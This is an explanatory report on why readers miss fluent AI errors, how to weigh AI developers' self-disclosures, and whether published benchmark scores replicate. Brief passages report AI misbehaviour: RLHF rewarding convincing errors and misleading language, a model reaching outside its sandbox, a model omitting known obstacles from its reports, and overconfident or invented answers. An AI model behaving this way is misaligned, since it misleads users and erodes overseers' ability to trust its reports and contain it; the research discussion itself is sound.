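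The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed, and those that an opponent noticed but the court never mentioned in a decision. It covers filings by people who represented themselves as well as by lawyers. Each entry reflects both a model's error in inventing a citation and the filer's failure to look it up, and the decision often doesn't identify the model. The main limitation is that nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. The count could keep rising even as models invent fewer citations per filing, because more people use them or because judges have learned to check.

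## Experiments on readers: how fluent text hides mistakes

People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, which helps to explain how invented citations get past lawyers. Psychologists call this ease of reading "processing fluency", and it can influence readers even when it is unrelated to the content. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the clearly legible statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the less legible ones.

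Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) that polished prose once took education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of the writer's competence. Someone who knew nothing about contract law would have struggled to write ten smooth pages on it. A language model can easily produce such pages whether or not they are correct, so fluency no longer helps a reader tell its true statements from its false ones.

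Fluency may even make false claims harder to spot. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people recognised an AI's true tweets faster and more accurately than people's, but were worse at spotting the AI's false ones. This may be because the AI's tweets were easier to read.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

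When a language model chooses an answer, it assigns that answer a probability, which researchers can often read out, but users see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first round, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default.

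The researchers compared readers with models in two ways. The first measure is calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and checks each group's average confidence against the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If readers are 90% confident on average about a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. Readers' calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

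That overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose similar numbers of questions for most levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as on an ordinary set of questions would have looked overconfident.

The other measure avoids this problem because it depends only on whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models had given the right answer the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers gave it the higher rating about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, but most of it did not reach the readers.

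Participants also had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

A second round, with 179 new participants, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Other versions had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with long explanations (54%) than with none (57%).

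Readers adjusted their confidence to the wording. "I am not sure" lowered it, "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less, and "I am sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues had varied this wording independently of the model's actual confidence, so a confident explanation could accompany an answer the model had given a low probability. They then excluded the ratings in which the wording and the probability didn't match. In the remaining ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, for all three models.

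This is promising, but it was a simulation on existing ratings, and no new readers used a chatbot that worked this way. Even readers who adopted the model's confidence exactly would still misjudge about one pair in four.

### Explanations and long lists of references

Explanations have misled readers in other experiments too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin of research on how people use AI advice, describes a large 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

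*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge an AI's answers. People given an AI-written explanation accepted more answers than those given only the source document, and so missed more errors. They didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the document, but having it increased their trust in the AI that produced the answers. Asking users whether they trust a feature may therefore not reveal how it affects them.

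References can also mislead readers if nobody opens them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge chatbots' answers over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. In the last round, the team asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected.

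Oliveira and colleagues provide evidence that academics who know they are looking for errors can still overlook them. They also conclude that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more plausible and fluent. Their examples are vivid, but the study can't establish this. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the paper gives no rate at which they missed errors. The questions and scoring forms also changed from round to round, so nobody can isolate the effect of fluency.

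### Training models to win approval

Developers may make a model's errors harder to notice when they train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones rated highly. If the raters miss a well-written error, the training rewards it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that people working under time limits accepted more of a model's wrong answers as correct after the model had been trained this way, although it had not become better at the tasks.

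In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues later tested how this kind of training affects a model's language. After the training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On one of their benchmarks, Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

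Liang and colleagues counted misleading phrases but didn't test whether readers believed more falsehoods, so their result is weaker evidence than Wen's on the main point. Both teams also trained models specially for their experiments. Commercial developers now also train heavily on problems with checkable answers, where a convincing error isn't rewarded, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating user satisfaction as evidence of accuracy.

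### Whether warnings make people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check its output at least sometimes and 13% said they always do.

Other surveys found less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content. In another, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted the output without checking. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because "at least sometimes" is a low bar and people probably overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result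 looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, a habit that catches clumsy errors but misses fluent ones.

Several experiments have tested the standard warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT arguing for the other. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

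The title claims more than this result can support. The students already gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people in earlier studies gave to advice in general, so a warning could not have lowered it much further. The sample was also so small that the results are compatible with the warning having roughly halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the experiment did not test whether a warning helps people catch plainly wrong advice.

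Spearing and colleagues tested ChatGPT's warning on a more general sample. In the first of two experiments, with 603 participants, people read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. They then rated how far they agreed with statements, for example that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit everyone. Those who saw the warning after the article agreed about as much as those who didn't. A longer text explaining why AI systems produce biased or invented claims lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

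In the second experiment, with 620 participants, a correction stating that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading did reduce the article's influence. When people read both the general explanation and the correction, their views were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. A chatbot can't attach such a correction to its own errors unless someone has already found them.

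The best result for a general warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The study gave 400 participants logic questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. A disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar questions.

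Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and rewriting the advice so that people had to work out the answer. Neither made people better at following only the good advice. The interventions tended to make people rely less on the model overall, so they missed useful help as well as avoiding errors. Each participant answered only two questions of each type, so even the disclaimer's success needs to be replicated.

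*The Transparency Trap* (2026) takes the criticism further, claiming in its title that disclaimers create overconfidence. The study asked 52 mostly young and highly educated respondents to rate their own trust, but didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer. This is too little evidence to show that warnings do harm.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more effective. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues covering three kinds of task, descriptions of these failures helped people find more errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. This makes sense, since a warning that applies equally to every answer gives no reason to check one answer rather than another.

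Kelley and colleagues also advise against vague, repeated warnings. Their respondents disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred being told to check the results. Three of the five authors work at Google, which has an obvious interest in friendlier wording, and how much people like a message is a poor guide to whether it changes what they do. Still, the experiments mostly support this advice.

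### Labels, and a display of sources

A "Made with AI" label shows readers where a text came from but not whether it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared this label with a display that showed how many of a text's claims had been verified, such as "5/5", and named the sources. Their 81 participants each read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were true, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Participants rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

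| What participants saw | Average rating, fabricated texts | Average rating, true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Display of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

With the text alone, participants rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true texts, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The display separated the two clearly, but it was always right because the researchers set it by hand to show full support for true texts and none for false ones. The experiment shows that people will use a reliable signal if they have one.

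It is hard to build a reliable signal of whether an answer is accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model judged to be hallucinated. It split each answer into claims, searched the web for each claim, and lowered the answer's score if the model contradicted itself when asked the same question several times. It ranked a sound answer above a hallucinated one only 53.5% of the time. Ranking answers by the amount of supporting material alone did slightly worse than chance, partly because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions. In a real product, showing people such a score could make them more confident in an error.

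The assignment of topics is another weakness. Everyone who saw a true text without a label or display read about quantum computing, while the unmarked fabrications were about silk or matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, that would distort the first row of the table.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that AI labels impose a "transparency penalty" on accurate text. Their own figures don't show one, since labelled true texts scored higher than unlabelled ones, although the topics differed here too. They cite better evidence from experiments by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true or had been written by people. But an experiment with health content found no significant overall effect, and another found that labels had the desirable effect of reducing belief in misleading AI-generated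 image posts.

Readers also rate text lower when they merely suspect that AI wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge abstracts of research papers. Some were the human originals, and a fairly small model had written or edited the others. The readers were confident that they could tell which were which, but they couldn't do so reliably. Their guesses still affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts. So an AI label may lower trust in some falsehoods, but it also lowers trust in some true statements and doesn't help readers tell them apart.

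### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

Most of these experiments were short and low-paid, and participants had little to lose. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' studies spent about ten minutes and earned less than two dollars. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of at most a fifth of a participant's pay. A person deciding whether to take a drug, or a lawyer whose licence is at risk, has more reason to be careful. Some lawyers have still filed invented citations, which suggests that high stakes don't eliminate the problem, but these experiments can't show how much high stakes reduce it.

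The researchers also tended to choose material that participants didn't know. Zhang and colleagues excluded experts in the three topics, and Steyvers and colleagues expected most people to find their exam questions difficult. This resembles ordinary chatbot use, since people often ask about things they don't know. The results don't necessarily apply to specialists reading about their own field, who have other ways to notice mistakes.

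Many of the experiments also discouraged checking. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, and Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine couldn't easily settle. Such experiments measure how well people judge a text by reading it, not how well they would judge it if they could look things up. Blanchard and colleagues complain that most studies record whether people relied on an answer, but few record whether they doubted it or tried to check it. One exception, by Liu and colleagues, logged how 77 people worked with a chatbot into which the researchers had inserted plausible errors. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task at the start.

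The models tested in these experiments are old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are several generations behind current systems, and even GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many kinds of question, so trusting them is more often justified. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people who see fewer mistakes may stop checking. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues described checking results at first, then trusting them more with use. No experiment here followed people for long enough to show whether they end up accepting fewer mistakes or more as models improve.

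None of these limits gives readers a way to recognise a well-written error from the prose alone. Readers who can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones can do little better than rely on how often the model is right on that kind of question. Neither the answer nor the usual warning includes that information. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for it, and one wanted to know which categories were more reliable and what percentage of errors to expect. Measured error rates could provide this information if the test questions resemble the reader's own.

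A model's score when tested alone may not show how well people do when using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Part of that gap arose in the conversations between people and the models, so a patient relying on the developer's figure would also need to know how people perform with the model.

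## Theory: when a company's statement about itself is informative

Even when readers can't judge a statement from its wording, they can ask whether the company would have made it if the truth were different. Around 1980, economists worked out much of the theory of what a buyer can conclude from a seller's claims or silence, using examples such as boxes of fruit, diamonds and used cars.

### Why silence should be bad news

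Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the only seller of a new product could mislead customers by keeping quiet. The seller could reveal as little as it liked but could not lie, because anyone could check its claims after the sale. For example, if the seller of a box that can hold 100 apples promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they should conclude that it is empty.

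The same reasoning applies to AI models, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a model's error rate is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and customers would pay $90, $60 or $30 a month respectively if they knew which. If no developer published its rate, customers would pay the average, $60, so a developer with a low rate would gain $30 by publishing. Once customers expect this, they infer that a silent developer has a medium or high rate and will pay it only $45. A developer with a medium rate now gains $15 by publishing. That leaves only the developer with a high rate, which customers pay $30 whether it publishes or not. Economists call this process unravelling.

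In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. If the market for AI models worked this way, a ban on false statements would make laws requiring disclosure unnecessary.

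### Where AI developers depart from the theory

Unravelling requires claims that buyers can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. A public benchmark score is fairly similar to the diamond's weight, since outsiders can rerun the test once the model is on sale. OpenAI's claim of "a new standard for professional work" is more like the doctor's boast.

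Some claims are specific but still hard to check. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. Questioning a finished model therefore can't establish that the developer has listed all the model's training data. It also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it.

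Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. They assume the worst when a seller won't say how many apples there are, because any seller can count them. Suppose that half of all developers have never measured their error rate, and customers can't tell which half. A silent developer is then three times as likely not to know its rate as to be hiding a high one. In the pricing example, customers would pay it $52.50, so the worst developer would gain $22.50 by staying silent.

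Buyers can safely assume that a large developer has run a well-known benchmark. They can be much less sure that it has measured error rates in ordinary use, which only the developer can do, or that it has found any rare dangerous behaviour. This uncertainty may also lead a company that expects a bad result not to run the test.

Another condition is that disclosure costs nothing. Publishing a test score costs little, but publishing the details of a model may help rivals or people who want to misuse it. If disclosure cost $20 in the example, a developer with a medium error rate would be left with $40 after publishing but could get $45 by staying silent. So silence is weak evidence of a problem when an honest company would also have a good reason to stay silent. For instance, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture, which a company with nothing embarrassing to hide might well keep from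 competitors too.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too complicated to describe. Their sellers can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. AI developers generally don't compensate customers for wrong answers. That may be a bad sign, but Grossman's basic model assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of failure, whereas a chatbot's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it, and many of its errors go unnoticed. Lawsuits are easy to observe, and several developers do promise to cover business customers' legal costs if they are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output.

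### Readers who are not suspicious enough

The theory also holds only if buyers assume the worst when a company withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which senders could reveal private information or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI models seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what an unpublished score was.

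In another experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to tell the truth but could make it hard to read. Each sender saw a number from 1 to 10 and reported it either as a single figure or as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders did better when the guess was higher, and receivers when it was more accurate. If receivers had been suspicious enough of long sums, only senders with the lowest number would have had any reason to use them.

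In fact, senders used short reports, of five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. As the game went on, they tended to state high numbers plainly and hide low ones in long sums. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high when the number was low or middling. Receivers still did this in the second half, even though they learned the true number after every round. About 13% of participants overestimated the average number behind complex reports, and 34% overestimated their own score on a maths test. People who did either tended to guess too high by a larger margin.

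These results are relevant to system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. A developer can truthfully disclose a bad result on page 200 and expect few customers to find it. But a long card doesn't show that its developer is hiding something, because a company that runs many tests needs many pages to report them, whereas complexity in the experiment had no honest purpose.

Milgrom analysed a related case, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable results, and the buyer should assume the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading ten benchmark scores in a release post could apply the same rule, but only if they had some idea of which other tests the developer ran.

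### Statements that cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk* distinguishes them from verifiable information by the fact that the messages available to the speaker don't depend on the facts. A company can call its model safe whether or not it is, but it can produce genuine records of the model passing a test only if the model passed.

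Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener share some interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker will then report only a broad category, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

To see why, suppose that a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A regulator wants safeguards that match the risk, while the developer wants safeguards that suit a risk 10 points lower. The developer can't credibly report exact figures, because if the regulator believed them, a developer with a risk of 65 would report 55. It can credibly report "low" for any risk up to 70 and "high" for anything above. The regulator then treats "low" as 35 and "high" as 85, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 70 would like to be treated as 60, which is halfway between 35 and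 85, so it has no preference between the two words. Every other developer does better with the honest word. If the developer wanted to be treated as only 5 points less risky, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted a difference of 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

In this example, "low" lowers the regulator's estimate by 15 points, from 50 to 35, while "high" raises it by 35 points, to 85. The reassuring "low" is less informative because developers with a wide range of risks use it.

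Most statements by AI developers fall between cheap talk and checkable claims, because lying is possible but risky. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this case. A developer that lies risks an employee leaking the truth, an outsider rerunning the test, or a regulator imposing a penalty. These risks vary greatly between statements, so a reader has to weigh each statement separately.

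### Weighing a statement with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of hearing it if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the statement's weight, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, which makes the ratio 1. The notice under a chatbot's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes is nearly neutral, because a company would display it whether the error rate was 1% or 30%.

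The table uses illustrative numbers for two statements a company might make, a reassurance that its model rarely invents citations and an admission that the model often presents guesses as facts. The reader initially gives each claim a 50% chance of being true.

| What the reader finds | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if the claim is false | Ratio | Reader's belief in the claim afterwards |
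|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives the reassurance | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| It doesn't give the reassurance | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| The company makes the admission | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| It doesn't make the admission | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 42% |

The reassurance hardly changes the reader's mind because a company with a bad model would probably offer it too. A company with the flaw would admit it only 30% of the time, but an admission still changes the reader's mind a great deal because a company without the flaw would almost never claim to have it. A missing reassurance is a fairly strong warning, since almost any company that could give one would. The absence of an admission is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have the flaw.

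These percentages are guesses, and different ones can change the result considerably. The most important percentage is usually the chance that the company would make the statement if it were false. If outsiders could easily test the claim about citations, a company with a bad model might make it only 5% of the time. The reassurance would then have a ratio of 19 and outweigh the admission. Repeating a statement adds little evidence, because a company willing to make a false claim in its release post would probably repeat it in an interview.

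Many admissions also contain a reassurance. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox 3.1% of the time. That report is strong evidence that the model sometimes does so, but weaker evidence that the rate is no higher.

### When a warning serves the company

Admitting most of the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported goes against the companies' commercial interests. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and Claude Opus 5 sounds confident when it isn't. Few customers will pay more for either trait. But admitting some flaws does a company little harm, especially when it is replacing the model that has them. When OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination score next to GPT-6 Astra's much lower one, the older model's bad result helped to sell the newer model.

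Warnings that a model is dangerous are harder to interpret, because a dangerous model is also a capable one. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology company's inflated claims and turns them into threats. Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that AI companies' talk of catastrophe was a way to sell their products. That year Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Strict rules prompted by such fear might burden open-source developers more than large companies.

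Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, responded to the claim that companies invented the fear of AI by saying that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is a good answer, since he had no product to promote. But it supports the general view that AI may be dangerous, and does little to confirm a company's warning about a particular model.

A self-serving warning is weaker evidence than an admission that hurts the company, as the critics say, but it can still be evidence of danger. A company whose model really is dangerous has the same commercial motive to issue a warning as a company whose model is harmless, and it has better reasons as well. Suppose the first would issue a warning 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a warning would raise a reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 50% to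 60%. A warning would be evidence that the model is harmless only if companies with harmless models issued warnings more often than companies with dangerous ones. That could happen if companies with dangerous models kept quiet to avoid regulation, but the critics would need to show that it does.

A company's warning is more convincing when it is specific enough to check or when the company gives something up. Nobody could check OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-2, but Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude Mythos was easier to test, because software maintainers can confirm whether the flaws the model reports are real. Holding back a finished product also loses the company sales, though the publicity may make up for some of the loss.

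Warnings can also protect a company in court, where it can argue that customers or investors knew the risks. Warning of everything is safest for the company, so readers learn very little from a long list of possible harms in a share prospectus. They learn more from specific statements, but a company can have mixed motives for making even those. Anthropic admitted in its amended share-sale filing, when discussing the speed of its AI research, that a risk had grown, but an investor could also read this as good news about productivity.

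### The record of industry-funded drug trials

Companies have been testing their own products for much longer in medicine than in AI. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device research with research that had other sponsors. The review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturers' sponsorship led to more favourable results and conclusions.

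Standard assessments of bias could not explain the difference, so the company-sponsored trials were not simply worse run. The cause may be choices that these assessments don't fully capture, such as which rival treatment to test against and at what dose. An AI developer makes similar choices when it decides which benchmark to report and which effort settings to compare. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their results about 17% less often than those of other studies. That estimate comes from only six papers, and the true difference could be from 2% to 30%. Still, it is a reason to read a developer's results separately from its conclusions.

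*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers more recent trials and reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80% of the 106 funded jointly by industry and others. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public full protocol (the detailed plan of a trial) and 84% of those without one, a gap that chance could easily explain.

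The 92% could arise without bias, because companies tend to pay for large trials of treatments that have already done well in small ones, and successful trials probably attract more citations. If nine in ten of these treatments really were better than the alternative, unbiased trials would produce a figure close to 92%. But if only half were better, at least 84% of the treatments that weren't must also have had favourable results. A favourable result would then be at most 1.19 times as likely for a better treatment as for one that wasn't, the same ratio as for the reassurance about citations.

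Readers of drug trials can usually see who paid, since most reports declare their funding. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on evaluations of advanced AI models from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various aspects of the work. Some of the reports were by developers and others by outside organisations. The average score was 0.15 in the category that covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. But outsiders can rerun many AI benchmarks within days of a model's release, while repeating a large drug trial can take years.

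## Repeating developers' tests: do published capability scores hold up?

The most direct way to check a published score is to run the same test again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this for eight models, each from a different developer. It used GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark at graduate level.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z | p |
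|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

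The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. The z value is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. By convention, a gap is significant if p is below 0.05, which requires a z value above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight z values is close to either threshold. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

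This test can detect only large exaggerations. The gap is significant only if it exceeds 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek R1. A developer that added three points to an otherwise accurate score would have passed in every row.

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap over the seven was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, there would be about a 6% chance of at least six being higher. The average gap has a standard error of about one point, so chance could also explain it, but the data are also consistent with an average exaggeration of up to about three points.

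The gaps are smaller than the standard errors predict. About a third of random gaps should be larger than one standard error, but none of these is, probably because Epoch and the developers used the same questions. Much of the standard error reflects luck in which questions are on the test, and this affected both scores equally. The z-test is therefore even less likely to detect a small exaggeration than the table implies, and the one-point average gap may not be due to luck alone. Even so, one point is too little to change anyone's choice of model.

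### When organisations report different scores

A much larger comparison seems to contradict Epoch's result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so no comparison was possible. In 181 groups, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Among all the combinations with more than one reporting party, the share with such differences was only 7.2%, so it depends heavily on which results one compares.

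Noise explains some of the disagreement, and the 5% rule doesn't account for it. If each organisation's score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, two scores for the same model will differ by more than five points by chance about 16% of the time. With three organisations, the highest and lowest scores will differ by that much about a third of the time.

Most of the rest probably comes from differences in how people ran the tests. GPQA is simple to run, because the model reads a question and picks a letter. Scores on a coding or agent benchmark also depend on the tools the model gets, its time limit and the software around it. Published results seldom include enough of these settings to trace a disagreement to its cause. Epoch also ran all its tests itself under controlled conditions, while the larger collection includes leaderboards and community submissions of varying quality.

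The 51.9% includes disagreements between two outside testers and cases where an outsider's score was higher than the developer's, so it doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate. Both findings can be true if most developers report what they measured but scores from different sources often measure slightly different things. None of the eight gaps in Epoch's table would count as a divergence under the 5% rule.

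### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also mislead with accurately reported scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it tests several equally good versions of a model, and each score differs from their true ability by a random error. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it publishes the one with the most favorable error.

How lucky that error will be on average follows from the bell curve. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one error is below x standard errors. The chance that all *N* errors are below x is then Φ(x) multiplied by itself *N* times. That gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

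expected excess = σ × ∫ x · *N* · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(*N*−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For two versions this works out at σ/√π, or 0.56σ. The table gives some other values, and the last column assumes a standard error of 2.5 points, which is typical of Epoch's GPQA runs.

| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
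|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5.0 |

Most of the benefit of testing several versions comes from the first few. A developer that tested three and published only the best result would gain about two points without stating anything false, and Epoch's test wouldn't detect it.

The last row of the table comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the site's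 organisers tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd.

Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the version was experimental, so the statement was accurate if read closely. The organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Its GPQA score for the same model is one of the eight that held up in Epoch's comparison.

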